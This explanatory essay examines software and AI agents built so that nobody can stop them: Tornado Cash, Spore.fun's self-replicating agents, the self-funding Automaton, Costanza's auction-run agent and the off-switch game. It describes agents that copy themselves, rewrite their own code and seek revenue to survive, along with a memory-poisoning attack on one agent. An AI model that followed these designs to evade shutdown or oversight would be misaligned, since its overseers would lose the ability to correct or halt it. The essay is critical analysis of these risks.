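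Six users sued, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for them. The law allowed the president to block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. The court held that property must be something a person can own, and that ownership includes being able to keep others away from it. Nobody can do that with the permanent pools, which the court called "unownable, uncontrollable, and unchangeable". The court also noted that the sanctions had not prevented the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money.

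The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the blacklist in March 2025, and in April a district judge in Texas barred the Treasury from putting the contracts back. Semenov, whom the Treasury had blacklisted separately, stayed on the list.

The ruling gives only narrow support to the idea that giving up control of code can put it beyond sanctions. It interprets one word in a 1970s statute and binds courts in only three states, and Willett invites Congress to update the law. *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, a commentary by the law firm BCLP, notes that many DAOs keep some control over their networks, so the reasoning would probably not apply to them.

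That limit gives developers a reason to destroy the keys they could use to shut out thieves, because a contract is within reach of sanctions while its developer keeps a key but may not be once the key is destroyed. Lawmakers who dislike this result can change the definition of property or require a means of shutdown before release, as some newer statutes do.

### The people who wrote it

The court ruled that sanctions law did not cover the code, but Tornado Cash's developers were already facing criminal charges. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted one of them, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He argued that the pools ran automatically and that he could not intervene. The judges answered that he and his colleagues had chosen to build the system that way and were responsible for how it worked. Pertsev appealed.

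US prosecutors charged Storm in August 2023 with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. His lawyers argued that nobody can transmit money he does not control. Judge Katherine Polk Failla rejected the argument in September 2024, holding that the licensing statute does not require control over the funds. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm on the licensing charge, which carries a maximum of five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two. Prosecutors can retry a defendant after a deadlock because it is not an acquittal. Storm asked the judge to throw out the conviction.

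One builder who spoke to Hu and colleagues thought his team was legally responsible for an agent because they controlled whether it kept running. The Tornado Cash cases suggest that giving up such control would not settle whether someone is legally responsible, because what they did beforehand still counts, as does any related work they continue afterward.

Storm's case is an imperfect test of how courts will treat developers of unstoppable software, because he and his partners stayed involved. They kept running a website through which most people reached the pools, and they profited from TORN. Prosecutors argued that this was a business, and that its owners could have screened customers at the website even though they could not alter the pools. A jury might be more lenient towards a developer who published a permanent contract and then had nothing more to do with it. The US government has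 also become more lenient. Two weeks after the verdict Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that it would not bring new charges of this type against developers of truly decentralised software who have no custody or control of users' assets. A later official can reverse that policy. The Dutch judgment is harsher on such developers, because it treats the decision to make a system uncontrollable as part of the developer's wrongdoing.

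### Contracts that pay for crimes

Tornado Cash is a neutral tool that criminals also use, but someone could write a permanent contract whose only purpose is criminal. *The Ring of Gyges* (2016), by Ari Juels, Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi, examined such contracts and called them criminal smart contracts. Normally, a criminal and the person paying for the crime have to trust each other. A contract can hold the reward and release it automatically once it receives proof, so neither can cheat the other. The paper worked through contracts that buy leaked secrets and stolen cryptographic keys, and others that reward physical crimes.

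In 2016 the difficulty of proving a crime to a contract limited the danger. A contract can easily check by calculation that a stolen key works, but it cannot interpret a photograph. Allen and colleagues revisit criminal contracts with the example of one that offers a reward for vandalising the Washington Monument. The evidence would be pictures and news reports in no standard form, which ordinary contract code cannot judge but an AI model could. An AI model could also assess the value of inside information about a company, which a contract cannot do by itself. A language model would thus extend criminal contracts to crimes whose evidence has to be interpreted.

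Even a well-meant contract can turn into one of these. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* describes an agent that takes over a person's money when she dies. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes a hypothetical related rule that passes valuable agents to a named heir when their owner dies, and notes that such a contract can also offer a financial reward for the owner's death.

### What carries over to an AI agent

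The two cases apply to AI agents most directly where money is involved. An agent whose funds and fixed rules are in a permanent contract is as protected from interference as The DAO was, and its mistakes are just as hard to reverse. Marino and Juels report that Lobstar Wilde, an agent running on OpenClaw, tried to tip someone about $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. A bank can often recall a mistaken transfer, but on a blockchain the sender depends on the recipient choosing to return it.

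The comparison is weaker on what people can know before release. A contract like The DAO is a fixed text, short enough for an auditor to read in full and test. Sometimes the auditor can also prove mathematically that it has a certain property, such as never paying out more than a user's balance. Auditors can still miss flaws. A security firm had reviewed The DAO's code, and programmers were publicly discussing reentrancy in the days before the attack, when one of the founders assured investors that their money was safe. But the mistake was in a few lines of code where an auditor could have found it, and Ethereum programmers have since learned to reduce a balance before they send the money.

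A language model has no such lines. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as rules and on the text it receives after release. Testers can sample how a model behaves in many situations, but they cannot check every choice it might make the way an auditor checks every branch of a short contract. An auditor can still examine the fixed program around the model. If that program caps spending at $50 a day, the cap holds whatever the model outputs. The argument for letting contracts run without an off-switch therefore extends to an agent's hard limits but not to the decisions it makes within them.

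Even a correct, well-audited contract can become unsafe when circumstances change. Abrams (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that on 6 December 2026 the foundation, which supports Ethereum's development, warned that today's computers can attack a cryptographic system on which Tornado Cash and similar privacy apps rely. The foundation said that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are safe, but it urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their funds. The operator of an ordinary service would pause withdrawals and install a repair. Nobody can do either to Tornado Cash's pools, because the developers gave up that power in 2020, so each depositor has to hear the warning and act on it. Depositors who have died, lost their codes or stopped following the news cannot protect themselves.

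A fork would also work less well against an agent than it did against The DAO. The DAO could do nothing until someone called it, and its rules held the stolen ether in place for weeks. An agent can act unprompted and could move its money to another blockchain within minutes, long before a community could agree on a fork. A fork can return money, but it cannot withdraw a threat the agent has sent or a private document it has published, and it would not affect a model running on a rented server.

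That server is also a weakness the Tornado Cash pools don't have. Somebody owns it, so the Fifth Circuit's reasoning about things nobody can own would not protect it, and a government could order the owner to switch it off. The pools need nothing from their makers, because people keep Ethereum running for other reasons and users pay the fee for each transaction. An agent has to pay for computing for as long as it runs, and it stops when its money runs out.

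## Agents stopped only by running out of money or value: Spore.fun and the Automaton

The makers of Spore.fun and the Automaton treated running out of money or value as the proper way for an agent to end, while developers who want an unstoppable agent usually treat its need for money as a weakness to overcome. In Spore.fun, an experiment that began in December 2024, agents produced successors if traders valued their tokens highly and shut down if they did not. The Automaton, which the developer Sigil Wen announced in February 2026, stops when it can no longer pay for its computing. The makers of both projects promised agents that run without human control and relied on a market to determine which ones continue.

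### How agents lived and died in Spore.fun

Marvin Tong and a team at Phala Network, the company that rents out enclaves, built Spore.fun on the rule that "AI must be created only by AI". *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) explains why the project interested researchers in artificial life, who study programs that copy themselves with random changes. Older experiments, such as Tierra and Avida, produced a burst of new behaviour and then stagnated, perhaps because their closed environments ran out of new problems. Spore.fun's agents had to survive on the open internet, where they dealt with real people and real money.

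Each agent ran inside an enclave with a settings file, its "genome", that fixed details such as how often it posted and how it worded its prompts. It began by issuing a meme coin, a token with no business behind it whose price depends on attention. It then created its own login for X and promoted the coin there. It used the money it raised to rent the enclave from Phala. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the program copied the genome with random changes, set up a new wallet and launched a child with its own coin. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), holders of the parent's coin could vote on the child's characteristics and purpose.

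One of the developers explained the kill rule to Hu and colleagues in their interview study. If an agent's market value fell for two weeks, this triggered its health score and the enclave server stopped running the agent.

Other accounts of the rule differ, perhaps because the developers changed it. Hu and Rong describe a deadline. An agent that did not reach $500,000 within a set period, such as 14 days, destroyed itself, and its remaining money went into a communal treasury. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* describes a minimum value, below which the agent died and its parent received the money. These versions would kill different agents. A coin that slid from $5 million to $4 million over two weeks would fail the first test but could pass the other two, while a coin that stayed at $50,000 would pass the first and miss the deadline.

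None of these tests depends on what the agent has done. Under the falling-value rule, a trader with enough coins could also end an agent by selling steadily for two weeks, and one with enough money could keep it running by buying.

### What the market selected

Hu and Rong followed the experiment from January to April 2025. They collected more than 17,000 posts by the original agent, the great majority of which were replies to other accounts. They also traced the agents' coins and wallets on the blockchain and interviewed two core developers for an hour each.

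The breeding rule worked as designed. The second generation had two members, Adam and Eve, and the next three generations had six, four and one. By 18 May 2025, less than five months after the launch, all thirteen were dead. Only the original agent was still running. Its coin was worth $1.1 million in total, and its wallet held about $114,000.

The deaths are weak evidence of how useful the agents were. Automated traders called snipers watched the wallets that paid for new launches and bought up a child agent's first coins the moment they appeared, leaving none for ordinary buyers at the opening price. This wiped out the first generation of launches. The developers then spread each launch over seven candidate coins, but honest buyers complained, so the developers wrote a third version that launched candidates in stages, dropped those with suspicious early buying and revealed a coin's address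 only once the buying looked natural.

Money also poured into Adam's and Eve's coins almost as soon as they existed, before either agent had much of a record. Hu and Rong conclude that hype affected survival more than anything in the agents' original design. They also mention a later "meme-coin winter", a market-wide slump. In such a slump, a rule based on market value can stop every agent at once, whatever each has been doing.

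Adam and Eve also gave the experiment its most famous result. They had identical code, but they disagreed when a developer proposed letting people contribute traits to their offspring. Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its descendants, while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute the disagreement to the different memories the two had accumulated. That is possible, but two agents are very little evidence, since a language model can give opposite answers to the same question by chance. Tong then drew up different rules for the two lines. Adam's descendants would launch without protection from snipers, and Eve's would accept human proposals and limit how much any one person could contribute.

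### Who ran the server

Phala advertises that its own enclave servers host the agents. So the company whose team designed the game also provided the servers and enforced the rule that ended an agent. Hu and Rong add that the developers could terminate any agent at will with a kill switch.

Spore.fun's agents could therefore be stopped. The enclave supports only the narrower claim that nobody at Phala could read an agent's keys or write its posts by ordinary means. Even this depends on trust in particular companies. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* names the hardware vendor as the party an agent's identity depends on, and gives Intel's enclaves and Phala as examples.

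The agents could not change the two-week rule, but it applied only as long as the people running the server left it in place. They could have spared a favourite or stopped a successful agent early, and they had already stepped in with repairs against snipers when the experiment was failing. This should reassure people worried about harmful agents, but it gave buyers good reason to complain if they had chosen a coin because they believed no company could interfere with the agent behind it.

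### Poisoned memories

The attack that convinced a Spore.fun agent it owned a token worked through the agent's memory. Hu and Rong explain that each agent stored every reply, mention and quotation it received on X, and that this text influenced what it wrote later. So anybody with an X account could add to an agent's memory. They describe trolls repeating an insult until the agent started using it too. A false belief about property is more serious in an agent that controls a wallet.

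The enclave did not protect against this, and the kill rule could not be relied on to do so either. Buyers might have abandoned a coin whose agent was posting nonsense, but in a market driven by attention, the posts might just as easily have raised the price.

### The Automaton

On 17 February 2026, Wen claimed on X that he had built the first AI that earns its own existence, improves itself and replicates without a human, CryptoRank reported. He argued that a lack of permission, rather than a lack of ability, was holding AI back. ChainCatcher quotes him as saying that an assistant such as OpenClaw cannot buy a server, register a domain name or pay for its own computing unless a person is involved.

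Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's own documentation, describes a program that creates an Ethereum wallet on its first run and asks its creator for a name and a "genesis prompt", the instruction it will pursue. It then runs in the usual agent loop. It can run commands on a Linux machine, register domains, move money and rewrite its own source code while running. A successful agent can start a child agent by renting another machine, putting money in a new wallet and writing a new genesis prompt.

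An Automaton's credit balance determines how it runs. With plenty of credit, it uses one of the most capable models. When credit runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops tasks that can wait. At the critical level, it uses a model as little as possible while "seeking any path to revenue", so it does the least reasoning about its decisions when it is closest to running out of money. At zero, it stops.

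Three laws are supposed to restrain the Automaton. The first forbids harm, fraud and theft and overrides everything else, including survival. The second requires the agent to earn its existence by creating real value. The third forbids deception but also forbids the agent to obey strangers. According to the documentation, the agent cannot modify these laws and passes them on to every child. But they are only instructions to a language model, which may not follow them. The code is also open source, so anyone can delete the laws before launching a copy.

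Conway Research calls the Automaton "sovereign" and says that it requires no human operator. This is a claim of autonomy, and people may still be able to stop an agent that needs no operator. The creator's tool has listed commands for checking the agent's status, reading its logs and adding money, but none for stopping it. A creator who runs the program on her own computer can stop it without such a command, the way Summer Yue stopped her assistant. Otherwise the agent runs on Conway Cloud, and whoever administers that service's servers can switch them off. Wen wrote that he had bought more servers for the service. Most of the models on offer came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each of which could refuse service. The agents paid in stablecoins, which issuers can freeze.

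Not all of the early agents covered their own costs. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with Wen, reports that thousands of agents were running within days. Wen was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, which the agents used up within minutes, and had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. He wouldn't say much about which ways of making money worked. As long as he kept paying, the rule that an agent must earn enough to cover its costs or stop did not fully apply.

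### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, answered Wen on X on 19 February. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reproduces the opening of his post, which begins "Bro, this is wrong." He objected to "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs", which happens when an AI acts for longer before a person judges the result and can correct it. For now, he wrote, this produces "slop" rather than solutions to people's problems. ForkLog reports that he also warned that the risk of an irreversible outcome against humanity would grow once AI became powerful enough to be dangerous.

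EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* quotes another line of the post, "The point of ethereum is to set us free", and reports a second objection, that agents relying on models from a few large companies do not become independent by holding a wallet. If the Automaton depends on those companies, they can still stop it, which makes it less dangerous and weakens the first objection. A developer who answered the second objection by switching to an open-weight model on rented hardware would strengthen the first.

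Buterin had not changed his mind about agents in general. In the 2025 talk in which he compared AI to an engine and humans to a steering wheel, he described four roles for AI in decentralised systems. It could take part in a system, help people use it, help set its rules, or be the thing the system exists to produce. His examples of taking part included moderating discussions and distributing public funding. An agent in one of these jobs might act on its own, but people would decide its purpose and could change that purpose later. The Automaton's creator chooses its purpose only at the start. The documentation describes a full record of the agent's changes to itself, which she can see, but no way for her to give it a new direction.

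Other people around Ethereum have been building what such agents need. The Automaton registers its identity through ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard that lets agents find one another and check one another's reputations. Shaw Walters, who appeared on a panel with Buterin at the 2025 summit, co-founded ElizaOS, the software that runs Spore.fun's agents. ChainCatcher credits him with the vision of intelligence that continually evolves without a designer. Tomasz Stanczak, who spoke at the same summit and later led the Ethereum Foundation, was more cautious, contrasting strict contract code with language-model agents, which hallucinate and make "surprising decisions".

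In the interview, which took place on the day of Buterin's post, Wen argued on safety grounds that it was better to develop such agents in the open, where a community can watch them, than behind closed doors. Openness does help outsiders find flaws in the program. But Wen also said that agents with profitable strategies were keeping them secret, as human traders do. The public can then read the code that lets an agent earn money without knowing how a particular agent earns it, which they would need to know to spot a fraud. Watching also does not shorten Buterin's feedback distance unless somebody can act on what they see.

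Buterin wants control of AI to be spread among many people, whereas the Automaton's makers advertise an agent that does not need anyone to control it. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* reports that in December 2026 he opposed a plan to let one supposedly safe company gain a decisive lead in AI. He argued instead for spreading power through open access to models, distributed defences and international oversight.

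### Insolvency as an off-switch

An agent that spends more than it earns can keep running until its savings run out. If it has B dollars, earns r dollars a day and spends c dollars a day on computing, it stops after B / (c − r) days. Spore.fun's original agent had about $114,000 in May 2025. If its computing had cost $50 a day, a figure chosen only for illustration, it could have paid for more than six years without earning anything.

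This formula does not account for harm. An agent with the same costs gains another year if it cheats someone out of $18,250, and loses that year if it refunds the victim. An agent that gives good advice to people who cannot pay runs out of money and stops, while one that runs a profitable fraud continues and, under the Automaton's design, can pay for copies of itself.

Insolvency still has advantages. It works without anyone keeping watch, so it eventually stops agents that their owners have abandoned. It has no key for a thief to steal, and a government cannot order an operator to use it. If most attempts fail, as Wen expects, it will stop many agents. It is a reasonable way to deal with abandoned software, but it is far too slow to stop an agent that is already emptying people's accounts.

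Outsiders can also affect whether an agent survives. Anyone can send money to a wallet on a public blockchain, so a person who benefits from an agent's harmful work can pay to keep it running. An enemy can try to bankrupt a harmless agent by tricking it into spending its money. Insolvency also becomes a weaker check as computing gets cheaper, because agents can survive on less income. Wen expects falling model costs to help agents eventually outnumber people, but lower costs would also keep more harmful agents running.

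### Do markets reward useful agents?

The builders answer that an agent can earn money only by doing something people want. Conway Research writes that survival requires "honest work that others voluntarily pay for". According to ChainCatcher, only successful Spore.fun agents reproduce, so each generation builds on the successes of the last. The argument has some merit, since a customer who comes back probably got what she paid for, and an agent that depends on its customers' payments has to serve them better than one whose sponsor pays regardless.

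The argument works when buyers can judge what they are getting and when any harm falls on them. Fraud fails the first condition, as in a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' deposits and looks successful until deposits stop coming in. Many other harms fail the second. For example, an agent that sells stolen passwords may satisfy its customers while harming other people. The argument also fits Spore.fun poorly, because people bought the coins mostly in the hope of selling them for more, so the price reflected excitement rather than the value of a service.

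Reputation records such as those in ERC-8004 could help buyers avoid known cheats. They would do less to protect victims who never chose to deal with the agent, and a dishonest agent can start again with a new wallet. Human businesses face market pressure too, but societies rely on courts and police, rather than bankruptcy, to shut down a fraud that is still making money. That requires someone to have the power to shut it down.

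The Automaton's own rules support much of this point. If market pressure were enough to keep the agent honest, it would not need its first law, which forbids it to steal even when it is about to run out of money. MEXC's *Web4 Outlook* says the dispute is about whether making survival a goal distorts an agent's incentives. The answer depends on whether the model follows the first law when breaking it would be profitable, which an agent's bank balance does not show.

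COAI Research's *Position* connects the Automaton with a different danger, gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI systems take over the work and decisions that once depended on them. This can happen without any agent breaking a law or cheating a customer. The agents that contributed most would probably be useful and profitable, so insolvency would never stop them.

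## Two agents of 2026 that their creators gave up the power to stop

In spring 2026 the developer Andrew Russell launched Costanza, a language-model agent that manages a charitable treasury and that he describes as impossible to turn off. Costanza has no server of its own and instead pays strangers to run its model once a day. Someone who declines the job can't stop another person from taking it. Spore.fun's agents and Automatons in Conway's cloud, by contrast, ran on servers whose owners could switch them off.

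In August 2026 Keisuke Suzuki, a researcher at Hokkaido University, destroyed the upgrade keys for a much smaller experimental agent. Suzuki can no longer change the agent's rules on the blockchain, but whoever operates the agent can still stop it by closing a program on an ordinary computer.

### How Costanza hires people to run it

Costanza's money and rules are in a smart contract on Base, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum. The language model, Nous Research's open-weight Hermes 4 70B, runs on another machine, and each day the contract offers to pay someone to run it. AInauten's *Show HN*, which reproduces Russell's launch announcement, describes this arrangement.

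A reverse auction, in which the lowest bidder gets the job, decides who runs the model. If three people offer to run it today for $2, $3 and $5, the $2 offer wins. This keeps the agent's costs low, and nobody has to appoint an operator.

The winner must run the model on a machine with an Intel enclave and an Nvidia graphics chip that has similar protection. She sends the model's output to the contract with an attestation that the approved program produced it. The contract checks the attestation, carries out the model's action, and pays her. Without that check, she could ignore the model and submit an order of her own.

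Attestation alone does not remove all of the winner's influence. A language model's answers vary by chance, so a winner who could run the model fifty times and submit the answer she liked best would have real power over the agent. Such a design therefore also has to fix the model's input and its random choices before the winner starts.

Costanza needs a machine only during its daily run, so for most of the day no copy of the model needs to be running. An opponent cannot stop the agent by unplugging that machine, because the next day's machine may belong to someone in another country. A daily run is also much cheaper than keeping a server on. *Can an AI agent pay for itself*, a funding proposal on the website Manifund, describes an agent that received a wallet, a server and an instruction to cover its own costs. It earned about $1.11 in a month, while the server cost about $10 a day.

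Russell worked on Costanza for several months and built it partly as a safety warning. If one developer can make a harmless agent this hard to stop in that time, others could do the same with a harmful one. But publishing the design also makes it easier to copy. In its commentary on the announcement, AInauten calls Costanza a valuable reference for developers, but also a reminder of how fast "ungoverned agents tip over once someone tweaks the rules".

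### What it costs to silence Costanza

An opponent could win the auction by offering to run the model for almost nothing, then not run it, so that Costanza takes no action that day. To discourage this, the contract requires a bond, a deposit that the winner loses if she does not deliver. The bond rises by 10% after each missed day.

If the starting bond is b, the opponent loses b on the first day, 1.1b on the second and 1.21b on the third. Keeping the agent silent for n days in a row therefore costs

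b + 1.1b + 1.1²b + … + 1.1ⁿ⁻¹b = b(1.1ⁿ − 1)/0.1

| Days of silence | Bond lost on the last day | Total lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | b |
| 7 | 1.8b | 9.5b |
| 30 | 16b | 164b |
| 60 | 277b | 3,035b |
| 90 | 4,830b | 53,120b |

The bond doubles about once a week, so even a very rich opponent cannot keep this up for long. With an illustrative starting bond of $10, $1 million would buy 96 days of silence and $2 million would buy 103.

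Forfeited bonds go to the agent's treasury, so someone who attacks Costanza because they dislike how it spends its money gives it more to spend later. Silencing it for sixty days would add 3,035b to the treasury.

Short interruptions are much cheaper. An opponent who wants to block the agent on one day, perhaps because the agent is likely to pull its money out of a failing investment, pays b. If the bond returned to its starting level after a single successful run, an opponent could block the agent for seven days, let it act on the eighth and begin again. Over 64 days this would cost only about 76b and leave the agent with eight working days. Lowering the bond gradually can make this tactic more expensive.

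A high bond also discourages honest bidders. After 60 missed days, the next bidder would have to post a bond of about 304b to earn one day's payment, and she would lose it if her machine failed. If nobody took that risk, the agent would stay silent without the opponent paying anything more. Some rule has to lower the bond when no one bids, but the faster the bond falls, the sooner the opponent can afford to attack again.

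### Who can still stop Costanza

The bond protects Costanza only against people who attack through the auction. Russell acknowledges that the agent also depends on money, bidders, approved firmware from Google and his own power to approve new machines.

The treasury pays for each run, so Costanza, like the Automaton, stops if the money runs out. Costanza could cause this itself by giving all the money away.

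A government could forbid people to bid or deter them with sanctions. Almost everyone would have to stop bidding for this to work, because the agent needs only one willing bidder a day anywhere in the world, and a shortage of bidders lets those who remain ask for more. If the boycott succeeded, the treasury's money could be stuck for good unless the contract had another way to release it.

Google is a more serious dependency. The contract accepts results only from machines whose attestation includes an approved fingerprint of the firmware, the low-level software that starts a machine. If Google replaced the firmware on its cloud machines, the fingerprint would change and the contract would reject their results. A routine update could therefore stop Costanza by accident. Google could also stop it on purpose by refusing to rent suitable machines to bidders.

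Russell's power to approve new machines lets Costanza survive such an update. It also lets him stop the agent, though not immediately. If he refused to approve any new machines, the agent would stop once the last approved ones went out of use. A court could order him to refuse. Depending on what an approval covers, he may also be able to alter the agent, since someone who could approve a machine without a proper enclave could submit any result they liked. In that case, a thief who stole his key could do the same.

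He could destroy the key, as the makers of Tornado Cash did with theirs, but then the next firmware change might end the agent. A permanent smart contract avoids this problem because its blockchain keeps supporting old programs, whereas cloud companies replace their machines and firmware every few years. As long as Costanza relies on particular hardware, it can last only if someone is able to update its rules.

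An agent is sovereign under Hu and Rong's test if no single party can override its continued existence. Costanza comes close to passing over a week, since the quickest way for an outsider to stop it is to keep losing bonds. It probably fails over several years, because either Google or Russell could end it by not cooperating. Russell's claim that it cannot be turned off is accurate if it means that he has no switch that works at once, which is the kind people would want in an emergency.

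### Four permitted actions in place of an off-switch

Costanza may donate money, invest it, adjust the commissions it pays for referrals, or do nothing. The contract enforces this list. The model can write any text, but it cannot send an email or rent a server through the contract, which has no code for either.

This makes the agent's safety largely independent of its model. Costanza stays within the four actions even if Hermes is badly trained, replaced by a far more capable model, or fed false information, as happened to one of Spore.fun's agents.

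For the most part, the worst the agent can do is lose its treasury through foolish investments or wasteful gifts. The losses would fall mostly on people who put money in after being told that nobody controls the agent. They need an emergency stop much less than strangers do whom an agent could defraud or threaten.

Still, a few permitted actions can have many effects. Commissions pay people to persuade others, so an agent that raises them could lead humans to write a lot of misleading promotion. Investments depend on other contracts, which can fail. If the list of donation recipients is fixed, nobody can remove a charity that turns out to be a fraud, but if the agent can choose any recipient, it can use donations to pay anyone for anything.

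The contract itself could also be faulty, as The DAO's was. Limiting what the model can do doesn't protect against a mistake in the contract that sets the limits.

Costanza therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that an agent can reasonably lack an off-switch if fixed code outside the model caps the harm it can do and the people exposed to that harm have accepted the risk. The evidence is Costanza's design, since a few months without an accident would show little about an agent meant to run indefinitely.

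### What is lost as an agent's powers widen

Marino and Juels name three new ways an AI agent could cause harm if it can use cryptocurrency. These are autonomy (nobody can easily halt its payments), anonymity (its victims may not know who is behind the payments) and automaticity (it can make deals that a contract enforces without either side trusting the other). Costanza is fully autonomous in this sense, but its rules largely remove the other two risks because it acts through one public contract and cannot create new ones.

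If another developer copied the design and let the agent send money to any address, it could pay for stolen data. If she also let it send messages, it could threaten people or fake a charity appeal, and it could message and pay someone to do almost anything that its list of permitted actions leaves out. Such a list hardly limits an agent that can run its own code, as the Automaton can.

Each of these powers has a legitimate use. A human grant-maker writes to charities, asks for their accounts and visits their projects, and Costanza would probably choose better recipients if it could do some of this too. The restrictions that make it fairly safe also make it worse at its job, so people who want useful agents will always have a reason to loosen them.

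A daily spending cap would still limit the agent's payments, but no such cap works for messages, since a single message can contain a convincing lie or a private document. The worst outcome would then depend on what the model writes, and the case for having no off-switch would rest on trust in the model, which Costanza's design does not require.

### The agent whose upgrade keys Suzuki destroyed

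Suzuki's agent can do even less than Costanza. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* describes a neural network with 416 weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Hermes has 70 billion. At each step, Suzuki's network takes in five numbers and puts out five. Nobody trained it to do anything. Suzuki wanted to know what makes a piece of software a particular individual, so that others can tell it from a copy or an impostor.

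The paper tries to solve this by computing the network's weights from the agent's private key. At every step, the operator's computer produces a zero-knowledge proof that the registered network made the calculation, and signs the result with the key. A program on devnet, a public test version of the Solana blockchain, rejects any step without a valid proof and signature. An operator who secretly swapped in a different network would be caught. One such agent ran for 2.36 days. Its host computer had to resume the run twice, and the program rejected none of its steps.

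Suzuki also built a version that has to pay to continue. The program deducts 10,000 lamports, the smallest unit of Solana's currency, at every step and blocks further steps once the balance falls to 10 million. An agent that started with 12 million could take 200 steps, and it took 168 in the recorded run. In a separate test, Suzuki drained another agent's wallet below the limit, and the program blocked its next step. The coins on the test network have no value and the agent earned nothing, so the experiment showed that the program enforces the rule but not that an agent can support itself.

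On 2 August 2026 Suzuki irreversibly gave up the authority to upgrade all of these programs, which anyone can confirm on the blockchain.

Destroying the keys also made a known flaw permanent. In the version that pays to continue, a stranger who copies an agent's registration proof can register the agent first and attach a key of her choice. She cannot control the agent or take its money, but its rightful owner can no longer register it. In a paper dated the day after the keys were destroyed, Suzuki explains the flaw and says that requiring the agent's signature at registration would fix it. Without an upgrade key, the only way to make that change is to release a new program and start again. This is easy on a test network, but it would be much harder for a treasury like Costanza's that already held other people's money.

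### What "unstoppable" covers in Suzuki's paper

Suzuki applies the word "unstoppable" only to the rules on the blockchain. To keep running, the agent needs Solana to keep working, its wallet to stay above the limit, a computer to produce the proofs, and an oracle (a service that reports outside facts to a smart contract) to sign the data for each step.

The operator controls the last two and pays the transaction fees, so she can halt the agent by withholding any of these. She can also seize it by copying its private key, which is stored unencrypted on her computer. If a thief copies the key, the agent cannot switch to a new one. This agent is far easier to stop than Costanza, despite its permanent rules.

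| | Costanza | Suzuki's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | The winner of each day's auction | The operator |
| Who pays for each run or step | The agent's treasury | The operator, who funds the wallet and pays the fees |
| Whose cooperation it needs | Bidders, Google, and Russell for new machines | The operator, who also holds the oracle's key |
| Quickest way to stop it | Win the auction and lose the bond | Close the program on the operator's computer |

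Suzuki disclaims three safety guarantees. The link between key and network shows which network took a step but does not limit what that network does, so it certifies "provenance, not benignity", in the paper's words. The network's small size does not limit the harm either, because the harm depends on what someone connects to its five outputs. If one output could trigger a large payment, a network of only 416 weights could lose a large sum. The agent's resources also have no ceiling, since anyone can refill its wallet.

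The paper also proposes several extensions, and Suzuki is most worried about someone adopting them together. An agent that earned and spent its own money would no longer need the operator's funds. Keeping its private key in an enclave, or splitting the key among several computers, would remove the operator's control over its steps. A committee of oracles would replace the one key she holds now. The agent could also produce offspring by deriving new keys from its own. Each change has an ordinary engineering purpose, and some fix weaknesses a reviewer would complain about. Together they would produce an agent that funds and copies itself and that no single operator could halt.

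For this reason Suzuki calls the agent's present dependencies "load-bearing for safety" rather than mere shortcomings of a prototype. The paper requires a vote-to-pause mechanism before agents are allowed to both earn money and reproduce. This mechanism would let enough members of the oracle committee suspend an agent, but neither the committee nor the mechanism exists yet. Since nobody can alter the current programs, Suzuki would have to write the mechanism into a new version before giving up the keys again.

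## What an off-switch is worth: the off-switch game and the value of binding oneself

Comparing designs such as Costanza's and Suzuki's requires some estimate of what an off-switch is worth. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small mathematical model to study whether an AI agent would have reason to disable its own off-switch. The same arithmetic applies to a developer deciding whether to include one.

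### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a human and a robot that tries to do as well as possible for her. The robot is considering one action, whose value to her is U. She knows U, but the robot knows only how likely each possible value is. It can bypass her off-switch and act at once, which is worth U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

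A robot that decides alone should act if the average value of U, written E[U], is positive, and otherwise switch itself off. Deciding alone is therefore worth max(E[U], 0), the larger of E[U] and 0. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when U is positive, which gives her U, and stops it when U is negative, which gives her 0. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)].

Waiting is never worth less than deciding alone. max(U, 0) is never less than either U or 0, so its average is never less than either E[U] or 0. If U might be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem in decision theory that a rational person cannot expect to do worse by learning something for free before she decides. In the game, the robot learns from the human's choice whether U is positive.

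Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An AI assistant is considering an expensive hotel for Alice, and the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice agrees, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking gains much less if the assistant is confident. With a range of −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking 40.5.

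### Keeping or removing the switch

A developer who releases an agent without an off-switch makes the robot's choice in the off-switch game for all the agent's future actions at once. Suppose she thinks her agent has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Without a switch, it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. With a switch that someone uses only in the bad case, it is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The switch adds 5, which is the expected harm it prevents.

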